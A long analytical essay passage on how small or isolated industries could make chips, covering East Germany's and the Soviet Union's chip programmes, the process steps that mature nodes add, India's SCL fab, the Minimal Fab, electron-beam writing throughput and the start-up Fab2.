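In 1973 the institute's pilot line made 250,000 to 300,000 chips of one series, and its total output was worth 15 to 20 million marks. If that series made up most of the value, each chip cost about 50 to 80 marks. That November, seven years after it began to develop chips, the institute completed a copy of a Texas Instruments calculator chip. The copy had about 4,000 MOS transistors, more than the Intel 4004, on 30 square millimetres.

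Hartmann claimed that by 1974 the institute had developed, alone or with partners, almost all the chipmaking tools in East Germany, apart from a few English imports. The optical company Carl Zeiss Jena was an important but reluctant partner. It refused to help with lithography until 1966 because its microscopes earned foreign currency. In 1970 it declined to deliver a measuring microscope that the institute urgently needed, because it planned to export the whole year's production.

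The institute had some help from abroad. A visit to West Germany in 1964 supplied essential information for building its dust-free rooms. The Soviet electronics minister gave Hartmann dust-measuring instruments and answered his questions about yield, and Hartmann used the answers to decide how large the pilot line should be. East Germany also obtained confidential manufacturing instructions from American companies, but Hartmann found them nearly useless because most went no further than published articles and others required American materials he couldn't get.

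Bad organisation makes it hard to tell how much of the delay came from the technology. At least thirteen senior officials were responsible for setting up the institute at some point between 1961 and 1963. After its work became secret in 1967, its staff had to attend technical meetings with other companies but say nothing. A better-managed attempt might have taken much less time.

Making the calculator chip in a laboratory did not make it cheap either. A factory in Erfurt began production in 1974, but Hartmann complained in 1982 that East Germans still could not buy cheap calculators.

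### The megabit chip

In 1977 East Germany's leaders learned that the country was up to nine years behind in microelectronics, according to *On the way to world class* (Marotz, 2014). They made the field a national priority. Billions of marks went into it by 1989, and the Stasi, the secret police, obtained embargoed hardware, software and know-how in the West, according to the Stasi file archive, the Stasi-Mediathek.

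The most famous result was the U61000, a one-megabit memory chip. With one transistor per bit, it had over a million transistors, about 260 times as many as the calculator chip. The ruling party's leadership ordered its development in February 1986, and the first working samples appeared less than three years later. Jungle World, a German weekly newspaper, reports that Carl Zeiss Jena and a Dresden company, Elektromat, developed and built the electron-beam writers, coating machines and ion-beam etchers for it.

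On 12 September 1988, the developers presented the chip to Erich Honecker, the head of state. The Heinz Nixdorf MuseumsForum's *Speicherbaustein U61000C* (2024) adds that employees had swapped the original for a similar part shortly before the ceremony, and that one of them still has the original.

East Germany had shown that it could make the chip, but not at a reasonable cost. The Dresden research centre produced only small quantities, and Marotz estimates that each chip would have cost 100 times as much as Toshiba's, which had been in mass production for two years. In 1989 a 256-kilobit chip, from the previous generation, cost 534 marks, 31 times the world price of 17 marks for a comparable one, according to Eurozine's *Sudden entrepreneurs*. The country's share of world electronics production fell from 0.8 to 0.4 per cent during the 1980s.

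Low yield was probably part of the reason. Even an official East German textbook, *Wissenschaftlicher Kommunismus* (1983), conceded that great efforts were still needed to match international levels of yield and production cost. But a high price per chip can also come from spreading the cost of tools and development over too few chips, and we can't tell from the price alone how much each contributed.

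The effort extended far beyond the chip factories. Salheiser (2003), in *Du und deine Elite!*, studied 4,451 senior managers in East Germany's electronics industry, which he says received enormous subsidies. That figure covers all electronics, but it gives some idea of the organisation around the research centre. At its 1986 congress, the ruling party, the SED, called for more domestic production of base and auxiliary materials for electronic components, and for closer cooperation with the Soviet Union and its allies on special equipment (*Protokoll 11. Parteitag*, 1986). Another SED document from the period covers the production of chipmaking tools, including high-vacuum components.

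Gerhard Schürer, who headed East Germany's State Planning Commission, called the country's chip programme "commercial madness". According to Eurozine, he was referring to its attempt to make 40 to 60 per cent of the world's range of chips. A minimum viable fab would do nearly the opposite. It would make a handful of coarse designs for decades, which would avoid most of the development costs and the need to replace its tools every few years.

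The price comparison also matters mainly to a country that can trade, which has little reason to make a memory chip for 534 marks if it can buy one for 17. A country that can't trade has to decide whether the chip is worth the labour and materials that go into it. A controller that runs a large machine could be worth making at 30 times the world price, though a memory chip for a cheap computer might not be.

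### The Soviet Union

The Soviet Union had far more people and raw materials than East Germany, and it had large chemical, optical and nuclear industries. It mass-produced chips, including a copy of Intel's 8080, a 1974 processor with roughly twice as many transistors as the 4004. So its industry was broad enough to make chips of that class, but it relied heavily on Western designs. According to Augustine, Soviet engineers and Hartmann's institute were copying the SN74 chips at the same time, with no contact between the two projects.

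Soviet industry was also less help to East Germany than its size suggests. East Germany's electronics minister ordered Hartmann to stop developing a photorepeater, a machine that copies a pattern many times onto a mask, because the Soviet Union was already making them and would sell them. Hartmann was sure this was wrong and carried on. The Soviet Union could not provide plans for a pilot factory, and the two planners it sent to Dresden in 1966 had no relevant knowledge or experience. Because it was unwilling to share a technology with military uses, these episodes are better evidence of its secrecy than of what its factories could do.

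Neither country worked entirely alone, and neither tried to find the smallest set of industries that could make a useful chip. Hartmann's institute came closest in 1973, when it made a chip of 4,000 transistors with mostly domestic tools. But it was in an industrial country with one of the world's leading optical companies, and it had an American chip to copy.

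## What do mature process nodes add?

Hartmann's calculator chip and the first microprocessors were made in factories that etched wafers in acid baths, doped them in furnaces and printed each wafer in a single exposure. By the 28 nm node, which reached production around 2011, new machines did nearly all of these jobs. Each machine solved a problem that appears below a certain feature size, so a simplified industry that makes larger features can skip that machine.

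### From 10 µm to 1 µm

As features shrink, wet etching is the first simple technique to fail. Acid eats sideways about as fast as downwards, so cutting through an aluminium film 1 µm thick also removes about 1 µm from under each edge of the resist. A wire drawn 10 µm wide comes out at 8 µm, a 3 µm wire at 1 µm, and a 2 µm wire disappears. Designers can draw the wires wider to compensate, but then they can't pack them closely. In plasma etching, an electric field drives ions from a low-pressure gas straight down onto the wafer, which gives nearly vertical walls. This requires a vacuum system, a radio-frequency power supply and gases that contain fluorine or chlorine.

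Diffusion has a similar flaw. Dopants spread 1.8 µm sideways in Carr and Mize's silicon-gate process, so the source and drain would meet under a 3 µm gate. Implanted ions stay close to where they land if later heating is brief.

Printing a whole wafer at once became a problem at about the same time, because several furnace steps slightly change a wafer's shape. If a 100 mm wafer stretches by ten parts per million, a pattern that lines up at one edge is off by 1 µm at the other. Chips with 10 µm features can tolerate that error, but chips with 1 µm features can't. The projection stepper, which the American company GCA began selling in 1978, can line up each small field separately. Its lens also shrinks the pattern and any errors in the mask, usually by a factor of five or ten.

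Finer printing then made bumps on the wafer matter. Two approximate formulas explain why:

smallest feature = k × wavelength / NA

depth of focus = wavelength / NA²

NA is the numerical aperture, which measures how wide a cone of light the lens gathers. The factor k was about 0.6 or more for early steppers, and better masks and lighting later brought it close to 0.3. A lens with an NA of 0.17 can print features of about 2 µm with 400 nm light, and its image stays sharp over a depth of 14 µm. With an NA of 0.6 and 365 nm light, the depth is only 1 µm. A few layers of wiring leave bumps about that high, so part of the next pattern would be out of focus.

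Chemical-mechanical polishing removes the bumps. A machine presses the wafer face down on a rotating pad, with a slurry of fine particles in between, until the surface is flat. Chips with one or two layers of wiring don't need it, because a film of melted or spun-on glass smooths the surface well enough, but the bumps add up with more layers.

### From 350 nm to 28 nm

Mercury lamps emit strongly at 436 and 365 nm. With 365 nm light, an NA of 0.6 and a k of 0.6, the smallest feature is 365 nm, close to the 350 nm node. Finer nodes use lasers, first krypton fluoride at 248 nm and then argon fluoride at 193 nm.

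The change to a 248 nm laser also required new lenses, photoresists and air filtering. Most optical glass absorbs light at 248 nm, so lens makers had to use fused silica almost entirely. A lens made of a single material can't bring different wavelengths to the same focus, so the laser has to emit an extremely narrow band. The old photoresists also absorb too much at 248 nm. In their replacements, light releases an acid, and each acid molecule sets off many reactions when the wafer is baked. A few parts per billion of ammonia in the air can neutralise enough of the acid to spoil the pattern, so factories had to start filtering their air for chemicals as well as dust.

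Copper wiring came next, because halving a wire's width and height quadruples its resistance per millimetre, and copper's resistivity is more than a third lower than aluminium's. Copper does not readily form a gas that a plasma etcher can remove, so factories cut grooves in the insulator, line them with a barrier metal that keeps copper out of the silicon, and fill them by electroplating. They then need chemical-mechanical polishing to remove the excess copper.

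Most large chipmakers adopted copper wiring at around 130 nm, but the American foundry SkyWater still offers a 130 nm process with five layers of aluminium. A simplified industry could therefore leave copper out at that node, though its chips would be slower.

At 65 nm, factories still printed through air. With 193 nm light, an NA of 0.93 and k = 0.35, the smallest feature is about 73 nm, and extra etching can make the gates narrower than the printed lines. For 28 nm they used immersion lithography, which puts water between the lens and the wafer. Water allows an NA of up to 1.35, so k = 0.3 gives 43 nm. That is just small enough for the wires, whose half spacing is about 45 nm. Many factories print the gates by double patterning, which splits a layer between two masks, in this case one for long parallel lines and one that cuts them to length. The generation after 28 nm needs double patterning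 for the wires too. Many 28 nm processes also replace the silicon dioxide under the gate with a thicker film of hafnium oxide, because electrons tunnel through silicon dioxide that is only about a nanometre thick.

### The nodes side by side

In the table below, a question mark indicates a rule of thumb for which no good public source exists. The 180 nm mask counts come from the GF180MCU PDK's *Mask Layer Numbering*, the public documentation of a GlobalFoundries process with 33 masks, six of them optional. The 130 nm counts are SkyWater's.

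Foundries rarely publish step counts, and people count steps differently. The 6502 took about seven steps per mask and Zeloof's Z1 about 16, so the table uses an assumed 10 to 15 steps per mask.

| Node | Light source | Masks | Steps (estimated) | Wafer | Factory cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 µm | mercury lamp | 8–10? | 80–150 | 100 mm | gap |
| 1 µm | mercury lamp, 436 nm | 12–15? | 120–230 | 150 mm | gap |
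| 350 nm | mercury lamp, 365 nm | 18–22? | 180–330 | 200 mm | $0.6 billion? |
| 180 nm | laser, 248 nm | 27–33 | 270–500 | 200 mm | $1.1 billion? |
| 130 nm | laser, 248 nm, sometimes 193 nm | 30–34 | 300–510 | 200 or 300 mm | $1.5 billion? |
| 65 nm | laser, 193 nm | 35–40? | 350–600 | 300 mm | $3.8 billion? |
| 28 nm | laser, 193 nm, through water | 40–50? | 400–750 | 300 mm | gap |

The costs are in 1997 dollars and are based largely on Rock's law, the rule that the price of a new fab doubles about every four years, so they can't show a sudden jump at any one node. For comparison, *Nanomodular Electronics* (2023) puts the longest modern processes at up to 1,400 steps.

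The number of masks rises most steeply between 1 µm and 180 nm, where it roughly doubles. From 180 nm to 28 nm it grows by only about half. With more masks, a fab must also lose fewer chips at each one to keep the same overall yield. If it can lose 5 per cent of its chips at each of four masks, it can lose only about 0.6 per cent at each of 32. The features are also smaller, so smaller specks of dust can ruin them.

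### What SkyWater's masks are for

SkyWater's 130 nm process, SKY130, has the best public documentation of any modern process. SkyWater inherited it from the chipmaker Cypress, and in 2020 Google persuaded SkyWater to publish the process's design kit, according to VLSIDA's *Google/Skywater 130nm Open-Source PDK*. The kit contains the rules and models needed to design a chip that the factory can make. People then had their designs manufactured for free in eight runs.

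A foundry loses little by publishing such rules. *Google/SkyWater and the Promise of the Open PDK* argues that the machinery largely determines them for an old process, so competitors could easily duplicate them. The rules specify how close two wires may be, but not the temperatures, doses and gas flows that produce the wires. Someone building a fab from scratch with the complete kit would still have to develop the process.

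Ansell's *Adding information about the masks used in SKY130* marks 34 masks as used in the process. Seventeen are for the transistors and other devices in the silicon, twelve are for the contacts and wiring, and five are for sealing the chip and connecting it to its package.

Many of the 34 masks are there for options that customers want: transistors with several threshold voltages, a higher second supply voltage, precise resistors and memory that keeps its contents without power. A plain logic process would need none of these. Removing the masks for them, along with three of the packaging masks, leaves about 21. Using three metal layers instead of five reduces the number to 17.

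This count is a rough one based on the names of the masks, and no one appears to have run such a process. Its chips would leak more or need outside memory, and large circuits would take more area because there would be fewer wiring layers. Still, the count suggests that about half the masks at 130 nm come from the choice of products, and that small features account for much less of the rise in mask count than the table implies. Small features do require better machines, and a 248 nm stepper is just as hard to build for a process with fewer masks.

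### India's 180 nm fab

The Semi-Conductor Laboratory (SCL) in Mohali, owned by the Indian government, is about the smallest fab that still runs a process of this class. It makes chips on 200 mm wafers, mainly for space, defence and medical uses, according to Outlook Business' *Tata Semicon, Israel's Tower in Race for ₹4,000-Crore Revamp Bid*. *From design to tape-out in SCL 180nm CMOS integrated circuit fabrication technology* (Basu, 2019) describes a process with four to six layers of wiring, made of an aluminium-copper alloy between films of titanium and titanium nitride.

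*Revisiting the Usage of Refurbished Equipment in India's Semiconductor Ecosystem* (Mittal and Bhandari, 2025) reports that SCL starts only 500 to 600 wafers a month, although Machinist's *SCL issues tender for Rs 4000 crore semiconductor facility upgrade* (2025) gives 700. SCL spends about $14 million a year on repairing and maintaining its equipment, or roughly $2,000 per wafer. A wafer holds over 1,100 chips of 5 by 5 mm, one of the two sizes that SCL recommends to designers. Maintenance therefore adds nearly $2 to the cost of each chip, before counting the chips that fail, which is negligible for a rocket's flight computer.

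That would be far too much for cheap chips. *Too cheap to matter* (Friday, Roussilhe and colleagues, 2026) puts the typical chip at around 2 mm², which means about 15,000 chips per wafer. SCL's maintenance alone would cost 13 cents per chip, while industry sells whole microcontrollers, with a 24 MHz processor and 3 kilobytes of memory, for around 10 cents. Friday and colleagues attribute such prices to established factories that need little or no further investment. A new industry would have to build its factories first, so today's prices are a poor guide to what it would spend on making old-style chips.

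SCL also depends heavily on other companies. It adapted its process from Tower Semiconductor, an Israeli foundry, and Outlook Business reports that Tower helps operate and maintain the line on site. The government now plans to raise capacity to 1,500 wafers a month. Evertiq's *Cyient qualifies for key bid in 500m India chip lab revamp* (2025) names the Indian company Cyient Semiconductors as the supplier of three more process technologies for the line.

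The upgrade's cost is $505 million according to DIGITIMES's *India's state-run chip fab upgrade puts public-sector model to the test*, while Mittal and Bhandari give an allocation of about $1.2 billion. The plan may also have grown, since Hindustan Times reports that SCL is to cover nodes from 180 nm down to 28 nm. Even $505 million is about $2,800 for every wafer the enlarged line could start in ten years.

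According to Mittal and Bhandari, SCL's tender accepts a refurbished tool only if the original manufacturer refurbished it and guarantees at least ten years of support, and if 80 per cent of the tool's life remains. They consider these rules too strict, because used equipment is cheaper and arrives sooner. But a fab that can't make its own spare parts has good reason to want the manufacturer's guarantee. India has run a chip laboratory since 1983 and still buys the laboratory's tools, its process and much of its maintenance.

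### Who makes mature chips

Friday and colleagues note that the industry no longer publishes production for each node, so it is hard to find out how the output of mature chips is divided among them. In their older data, for 2004 to 2015, new nodes mostly added to the output of earlier ones without replacing it. They cite analysts' estimates that the number of chips sold rose from 200 billion in 2018 to 500 billion in 2025.

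*Nanomodular Electronics* reports that processes older than 60 nm account for 90 per cent of the market and those older than 180 nm for 23 per cent. These can't be shares of value, since all mature chips make up only 40 per cent of the market by value. If they are shares of the number of chips, the 90 per cent roughly agrees with the Congressional Research Service's 88 per cent for all mature chips. Prototype designers also favour old nodes. Guthaus, Batten and colleagues (2023), in *NSF Integrated Circuit Research, Education and Workforce Development Workshop Final Report*, found that nodes of 40 nm and above made up nearly three quarters of bookings at two services that make small batches of chips.

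Most of this production is in East Asia. The OECD's *The chip landscape* finds that China, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the United States had 87 per cent of the world's wafer capacity in September 2025, counting all nodes. Friday and colleagues say that China makes the bulk of chips above 28 nm. *The global race for semiconductor manufacturing dominance*, by the market-research firm Yole Group, forecasts that China's share of foundry capacity will keep growing and reach about 30 per cent by 2031.

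### Who makes the tools

Far fewer countries make chipmaking tools than make chips. ASML in the Netherlands and Nikon and Canon in Japan have long dominated lithography. Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan supply much of the equipment for etching and depositing films, and KLA, also American, leads in inspection. Canon and Nikon still make new steppers with mercury lamps, because factories use them for the coarser layers of even modern chips.

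China is trying hardest to replace these suppliers, since the United States and its allies restrict what it can buy. Its companies NAURA and AMEC sell etching and deposition tools to Chinese fabs in volume. Progress in lithography has been slower. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), founded in 2002, has offered a mercury-lamp machine for 280 nm features and laser machines for 110 and 90 nm, but Chinese fabs kept relying mainly on imported machines.

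In September 2024 China's industry ministry listed a domestic 193 nm machine with a resolution of 65 nm and an overlay error, the misalignment between two layers, of at most 8 nm. A year later, press reports said that SMIC, the country's largest foundry, was testing an immersion machine from a Shanghai start-up called Yuliangsheng. Mass production is much harder than a test, because the machine has to stay accurate for thousands of wafers a day. China has perhaps the broadest industry in the world and strong reasons to hurry, yet it took more than twenty years to get from founding a lithography company to testing a 28 nm-class machine.

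### Is the mercury lamp a natural place to stop?

A simplified industry might stop at the last node that a mercury lamp can print, usually given as 350 nm. The limit isn't sharp. With k = 0.4, the formula gives about 240 nm for the same light and lens, and SMEE's 280 nm machine falls in between. To print features too small for the lamp, the industry would need the lasers, the fused-silica lenses and the sensitive resists all at once.

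Density is another reason to stop at 350 nm. If transistor area shrinks with the square of the node's nominal size, going from 3 µm to 350 nm fits about 70 times as many transistors into the same space. The next step, from 350 nm to 180 nm, fits less than four times as many. Continuing from 180 nm to 28 nm would increase density by another factor of about 40, but the industry would have to master immersion lithography and, in many processes, new gate materials.

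The argument is weak because it treats the lamp as the hard part of a lamp-based stepper. A 350 nm process has to place each layer to within about 100 nm, fifty times more accurately than the Hacker Fab's stepper does. The lens needs many glass elements, each polished to a small fraction of a wavelength. Russia inherited much of the Soviet chip industry and lost access to Western tools. WikiChip's *350 nm* lists Planar, a toolmaker in Belarus, among eleven companies with a 350 nm process. Yet Russian officials did not announce a domestic 350 nm lithography machine until 2025. It was developed with Planar and uses a solid-state laser instead of a lamp.

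Plasma etchers, ion implanters and steppers all become necessary somewhere between 3 µm and 1 µm. This is probably the hardest stretch for an industry that starts with little, because it needs several new kinds of precision machine within a few process generations. An industry that can't build steppers would do better to stop at 2 or 3 µm, where it can print the whole wafer at once and needs perhaps ten masks. One that can build them could sensibly stop at 350 nm, mainly because the next step costs a lot and adds little density.

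## Can small fabs and electron beams replace the large factory?

An industry that can't build steppers has two other ways to pattern features below 2 or 3 µm. It can make the wafer so small that a single exposure covers it accurately, or it can draw each pattern with an electron beam, without masks. Japan's Minimal Fab programme uses smaller wafers. Fab2, the American company that Sam Zeloof founded with Jim Keller, draws with electron beams in a smaller fab. It was called Atomic Semi until July 2026.

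### Half-inch wafers

Shiro Hara of Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology designed the Minimal Fab for customers who want a few hundred or a few thousand chips. Its wafers are half an inch (12.5 mm) across, with an area of 1.2 square centimetres. A 300 mm wafer has 576 times that area.

Each tool does one job and fits in a cabinet about 30 cm wide, 45 cm deep and 1.44 m tall, so a line of several dozen fits in an ordinary room. Each wafer travels in its own small sealed carrier. The carrier docks with a tool, which opens it from the inside, so the wafer never touches room air and the operators need no clean room or special clothing. Large factories also move wafers in sealed boxes, but they still filter the air in the halls around their tools.

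The small wafer makes alignment easier. Furnace stretch that causes a 1 µm alignment error across a 100 mm wafer causes only 0.125 µm across a half-inch one, so a single exposure of the whole wafer could be accurate enough for features somewhat below 1 µm. Small wafers also heat up quickly, and their vacuum chambers can be pumped out quickly. But a larger share of each wafer is wasted. If the outermost millimetre is unusable, a half-inch wafer loses 29 per cent of its area and a 300 mm wafer about 1 per cent.

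Hara aimed to build a complete line for about ¥500 million (roughly $5 million), a thousandth of the cost he assumed for a large factory, and to complete each process step in one minute. A line that finished one wafer a minute would make about 526,000 a year, with a combined area equal to about 900 wafers of 300 mm. A large factory that starts 50,000 of those larger wafers a month processes about 660 times that area in a year. If it met these targets, the small line would therefore need less investment per unit of wafer area, but the large factory's chips would have much finer features.

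The one-minute target is hard to meet for a whole line. A process with five patterned layers uses the exposure tool five times, so at a minute per exposure, a line with one exposure tool can finish at most one wafer every five minutes. Growing a thick oxide takes much longer than a minute on a wafer of any size. A hundred one-minute steps would take under two hours, but in practice a run takes more like days, which is still fast compared with the two or three months a wafer can spend in a large factory.

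The Minimal Fab programme's transistors mostly have gates several micrometres long, although its exposure tool can print finer lines. The programme has made CMOS on wafers with a thin layer of silicon on top of an insulator. Each transistor sits on its own island of silicon, so no doped wells are needed. The circuits are small, such as inverters, ring oscillators and amplifiers, and there is no sign of a microprocessor among them. The Minimal Fab has gone further than the home-built fabs, but it has not yet made circuits as large as those from the factories of 1971.

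It also depends heavily on existing industry. More than a hundred Japanese companies and institutes have taken part in it, and its standard exposure tool relies on a mirror chip, as the Hacker Fab's stepper does.

### Drawing with electrons

An electron-beam writer is an electron microscope that can switch its beam off. In a vacuum, a hot or very sharp tip emits electrons, and a voltage, typically 10,000 to 100,000 volts, accelerates them. Magnetic coils focus them to a spot that can be a few nanometres wide, and electric or magnetic fields steer the spot across the resist. In acrylic resist, the electrons break the long molecules into shorter pieces, which the developer dissolves.

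Electrons at these voltages have wavelengths of about a hundredth of a nanometre or less, so diffraction hardly matters. The lens is a wound coil in a machined iron housing, which is much easier to make than a stack of polished glass elements. An electron-beam writer can image the alignment marks on the wafer with its beam and shift the pattern to match. Commercial machines routinely align layers to within tens of nanometres this way, compared with 5 µm for the Hacker Fab's stepper.

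Zeloof converted a JEOL electron microscope. His resist was SU-8, an epoxy that hardens where electrons hit it. He built a controller that turned a computer image into two voltages, one for each axis, and fed them to the microscope's external inputs. The controller's digital-to-analogue converters had 12 bits, so the beam could stop at only 4,096 positions along each axis, or one every 0.24 µm in a field 1 mm wide. Zeloof found this far too coarse and wanted at least 18 bits, which would put the positions 4 nm apart.

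Switching off the beam was also difficult. Zeloof applied 2,000 volts to a pair of plates to push the beam aside, but the field between them was too weak. The beam only went partly out of focus and kept faintly exposing the resist as it moved. He had improved the plates by 2020, but he patterned the Z1 and Z2 with light.

Even good electron-beam machines have two weaknesses that affect transistors. Some electrons bounce back out of the silicon several micrometres from where they entered, so dense patterns expose the resist around them and software has to adjust the dose. Electrons that pass through a gate oxide leave positive charge in it, which shifts the transistor's threshold voltage. Heating the finished wafer in hydrogen repairs most of this damage.

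### Writing time

The main drawback is speed. The time to write a pattern is

t = D × A / I

where D is the dose (the charge per unit area that the resist needs), A is the area to expose and I is the beam current. Acrylic needs roughly 100 microcoulombs per square centimetre. At 1 nanoampere, a fully exposed square centimetre takes

10⁻⁴ / 10⁻⁹ = 100,000 seconds

or about 28 hours. Most layers expose only part of the surface. If the pattern covers a quarter of it, which is high for a layer of contact holes and low for some wiring layers, the time falls to 7 hours. A chip of 5 square millimetres then takes 21 minutes per layer, and one with 20 layers takes 7 hours. That is fine for a prototype, but one layer on a 300 mm wafer would take 205 days.

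The easiest way to speed this up is to use a more sensitive resist. SU-8 needs only about 3 microcoulombs per square centimetre, which cuts the 28 hours to 50 minutes. But sensitive resists are less reliable for fine features because they are exposed with fewer electrons, and the number that lands on each spot varies randomly. At 3 microcoulombs per square centimetre, a square 10 nm on a side receives 19 electrons on average, with a typical variation of 23 per cent. At 100 microcoulombs it receives about 620, with a variation of 4 per cent. A square 1 µm on a side receives nearly 190,000 even at the lower dose, so this variation is not a problem for coarse chips. SU-8 is a poor choice for most layers, however, because it is very hard to remove once hardened.

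Raising the current also helps, but it widens the spot. A higher current requires collecting electrons over a wider range of angles, which the lens focuses less well. It also packs the electrons closer together, so they push each other apart more strongly.

### Tennant's law

In the 1990s Donald Tennant of Bell Labs compared many lithography methods and found that the area they could pattern per hour (T) fell with roughly the fifth power of their resolution (R, the smallest feature they could print):

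T ∝ R⁵

Halving the feature size therefore makes writing 32 times slower, and a tenfold reduction makes it 100,000 times slower.

The physics of a single electron beam gives nearly the same result. Random variation stays constant only if each square of side R receives the same number of electrons, whatever the value of R, so the dose must rise as 1/R². The current that a typical magnetic lens can focus into a spot of width R is proportional to R^(8/3). Dividing the current by the dose gives a writing speed proportional to R^(14/3), or about R^4.7.

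Tennant's law has not held for projection through a mask. Between the 350 nm node and today's immersion scanners, the smallest printed feature shrank to about 40 nm. By that law, exposure should have become about 50,000 times slower, but scanners now expose more wafers per hour than the steppers of the 1990s did, and the wafers are larger. A mask lets light print billions of features at once, instead of one after another as a single beam must.

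The law overestimates how fast electron beams can write coarse features. It implies that a 1 µm writer could be ten billion times faster than a 10 nm one, but the electronics that steer the beam would reach their maximum speed long before that.

### How many writers would replace one scanner?

The Dutch company ASML rates its recent immersion scanners at about 300 wafers an hour. A 300 mm wafer has an area of 707 square centimetres, so one scanner covers about 212,000 square centimetres an hour. At the dose acrylic needs, and with a pattern that covers a quarter of the surface, electron beams would have to deliver 5.3 coulombs an hour to match that, or a current of 1.5 milliamperes. At 1 nanoampere each, that would take about 1.5 million machines, even if they never stopped to move or align a wafer.

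Matching the scanner with commercial single-beam writers would take about 150,000 machines on a 10 nm grid. Their electronics place the beam at no more than about 100 million points per second, and a quarter of a square centimetre contains 250 billion points, so writing that area takes at least 42 minutes. The number falls to 15,000 only on a grid of about 50 nm, where the limit is the beam current (100 nanoamperes or more) rather than the electronics.

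Multi-beam writers avoid this limit by drawing many points at once. Machines from the Austrian company IMS Nanofabrication pass one broad beam through a plate with 262,144 holes. Tiny electrodes beside each hole can push its thin beam aside, and the plate that holds them is itself a chip. Factories use these machines to write masks, and a mask pattern of about 137 square centimetres takes around ten hours. At that speed, a 300 mm wafer would take 52 hours per layer, and a factory would need about 15,000 machines to match one scanner. The machines write slowly partly because a mask has to be extremely accurate, since any error on it appears on every wafer.

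A machine designed for wafers could be much faster. The Dutch company Mapper Lithography planned one with about 13,000 beams that would expose ten wafers an hour, so 30 machines would match a scanner. The version it later installed at a French research institute was meant to expose one wafer an hour, so it would take 300. Mapper went bankrupt in 2018 before any chipmaker used its machines in volume production, and ASML bought its patents. The Californian company Multibeam now sells a writer with many separate electron columns, and SkyWater was its first customer. Multibeam claims its machine is more than 100 times as fast as ordinary electron-beam writers. If it means writers with a current of 100 nanoamperes, about 150 of its machines would match a scanner.

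| Machine | Time for one layer on a 300 mm wafer | Machines to match one scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Single beam, 1 nA | 205 days | 1.5 million |
| Single beam, 100 nA, 10 nm grid | 20 days | 150,000 |
| Single beam, 100 nA, 50 nm grid | 2 days | 15,000 |
| Single beam, 100 nA, 1 µm features, resist as sensitive as SU-8 | 1.5 hours | 440 |
| Multi-beam mask writer | 2 days | 15,000 |
| Mapper, later target | 1 hour | 300 |
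| Mapper, original target | 6 minutes | 30 |

The single-beam rows are best cases because they leave out the time for moving the wafer and finding the marks. The row for 1 µm features matches the scanner only in area, and the scanner prints lines about 25 times finer. Simpler machines are also a better choice for such coarse features, since this electron-beam writer would need almost six minutes for a three-inch wafer, about 30 times as long as the Micralign of 1974. The case for electron beams is therefore strongest below about 1 µm, where the optics become hard to build.

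A small industry would not need to match a scanner's speed. India's government fab in Mohali starts about 550 200 mm wafers a month, and a 180 nm process has about 30 masks. Writing all those layers with 100-nanoampere electron beams would take roughly 500 machines, which is a lot for one small fab. A modern scanner could expose a month's worth of these layers in about a day. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has proposed using electron-beam machines in bulk, which depends on building them very cheaply.

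Masks are also hard to give up because each one, once written with an electron beam or a laser, as is usual, prints thousands of wafers. An industry that makes a few designs for decades would get far more chips from its beam writers by using them to make masks, provided it could also build a projection printer. Writing directly on wafers makes most sense for many designs in small numbers, or for an industry that can make good magnetic lenses but not good glass ones.

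### What Fab2 has shown

Fab2 plans to mass-produce small fabs in a factory it calls a "fab fab". According to Tom's Hardware's *Jim Keller's startup is building a factory to mass-produce small semiconductor fabs*, the company designs and builds all of its own tools, down to the pumps, valves and gas lines. The fabs are meant to pattern pieces of silicon far smaller than a wafer and turn a design into a prototype within hours. Fab2 also offers Studio, a program for designing and simulating chips in a web browser.

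In an earlier recruiting text, Atomic Semi said such a fab was possible "with today's technology and a few simplifications". The company had already set up electron-beam writers, microscopes and 3D printers. According to a SemiWiki forum user's paraphrase of an interview, Keller compared the planned equipment to ASML's on a much smaller scale and said the idea's prospects depended on printing fast enough.

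Electron-beam lithography looks fast enough to make prototypes within hours. At a beam current of 100 nanoamperes, a 5-square-millimetre chip with 20 layers needs about four minutes of beam time. The other steps would take most of the day, since even the Z1, which used only four masks, took Zeloof about twelve hours.

The writer is poorly suited to volume production. Running without a break, it could expose about 315,000 2-square-millimetre chips a year. At about ten cents each, the price of the cheapest commercial microcontrollers, they would be worth about $32,000, before subtracting the cost of any other step. Tom's Hardware likewise concludes that the method suits only prototypes and small runs. An economy cut off from trade might accept the cost, but it would have to build many machines.

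Fab2 doesn't appear to have published evidence of a working chip. Simplify's *Fab2*, a profile on a job board, notes that the company has not disclosed its yields, its revenue or how many fabs it has shipped. Tom's Hardware presents Zeloof's garage work as the proof of concept and credits it with features of about 300 nm. His best-documented chips had gates of 10 µm and test lines of 2 µm, so the 300 nm figure can't refer to the transistors on those chips.

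The company's buildings are also in doubt. Tom's Hardware lists a 120,000-square-foot headquarters in Austin, a 30,000-square-foot site in nearby Lockhart for the "fab fab", which would mass-produce fabs, and the original 25,000 square feet in San Francisco. The Austin American-Statesman found no state record of the large Austin site, according to 商傳媒's *前科技高管晶片新創遷總部 奧斯汀成美半導體新據點* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. State filings describe a $3.9 million conversion of a warehouse into about 13,600 square feet of offices and research space, in two phases, the second due to finish in February 2027. The director of Lockhart's economic development corporation said that Fab2 had not set up there and that her office had never been in contact with it. The company may have leased more space than it is converting, but the Lockhart site seems to be only a plan so far.

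Investors are nonetheless confident. Fab2 raised $15 million in 2023, in a round led by the OpenAI Startup Fund, and $500 million in September 2026 at a valuation of $3.7 billion. They may have seen results that the company keeps private. Fab2 has enough money and staff, with about 84 employees as of May, to make a serious attempt. A published chip with a few thousand working transistors would be better evidence of its prospects than the valuation.

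### The steps that remain

An electron beam replaces the mask and the stepper but leaves the rest of the process unchanged. Chipmaking takes 10 to 15 steps per mask, and most of the work is still oxidation, doping, deposition, etching and cleaning.

In a small fab, the equipment for those steps can cost more than the lithography. The Hacker Fab's equipment list includes the $3,000 stepper, a $17,400 plasma etcher and a sputtering system for depositing films at about $18,400, including $11,400 for the pumps and pressure gauge. In large factories, lithography accounts for very roughly a quarter of equipment spending, so even a free and infinitely fast electron-beam writer would leave most of that cost in place.

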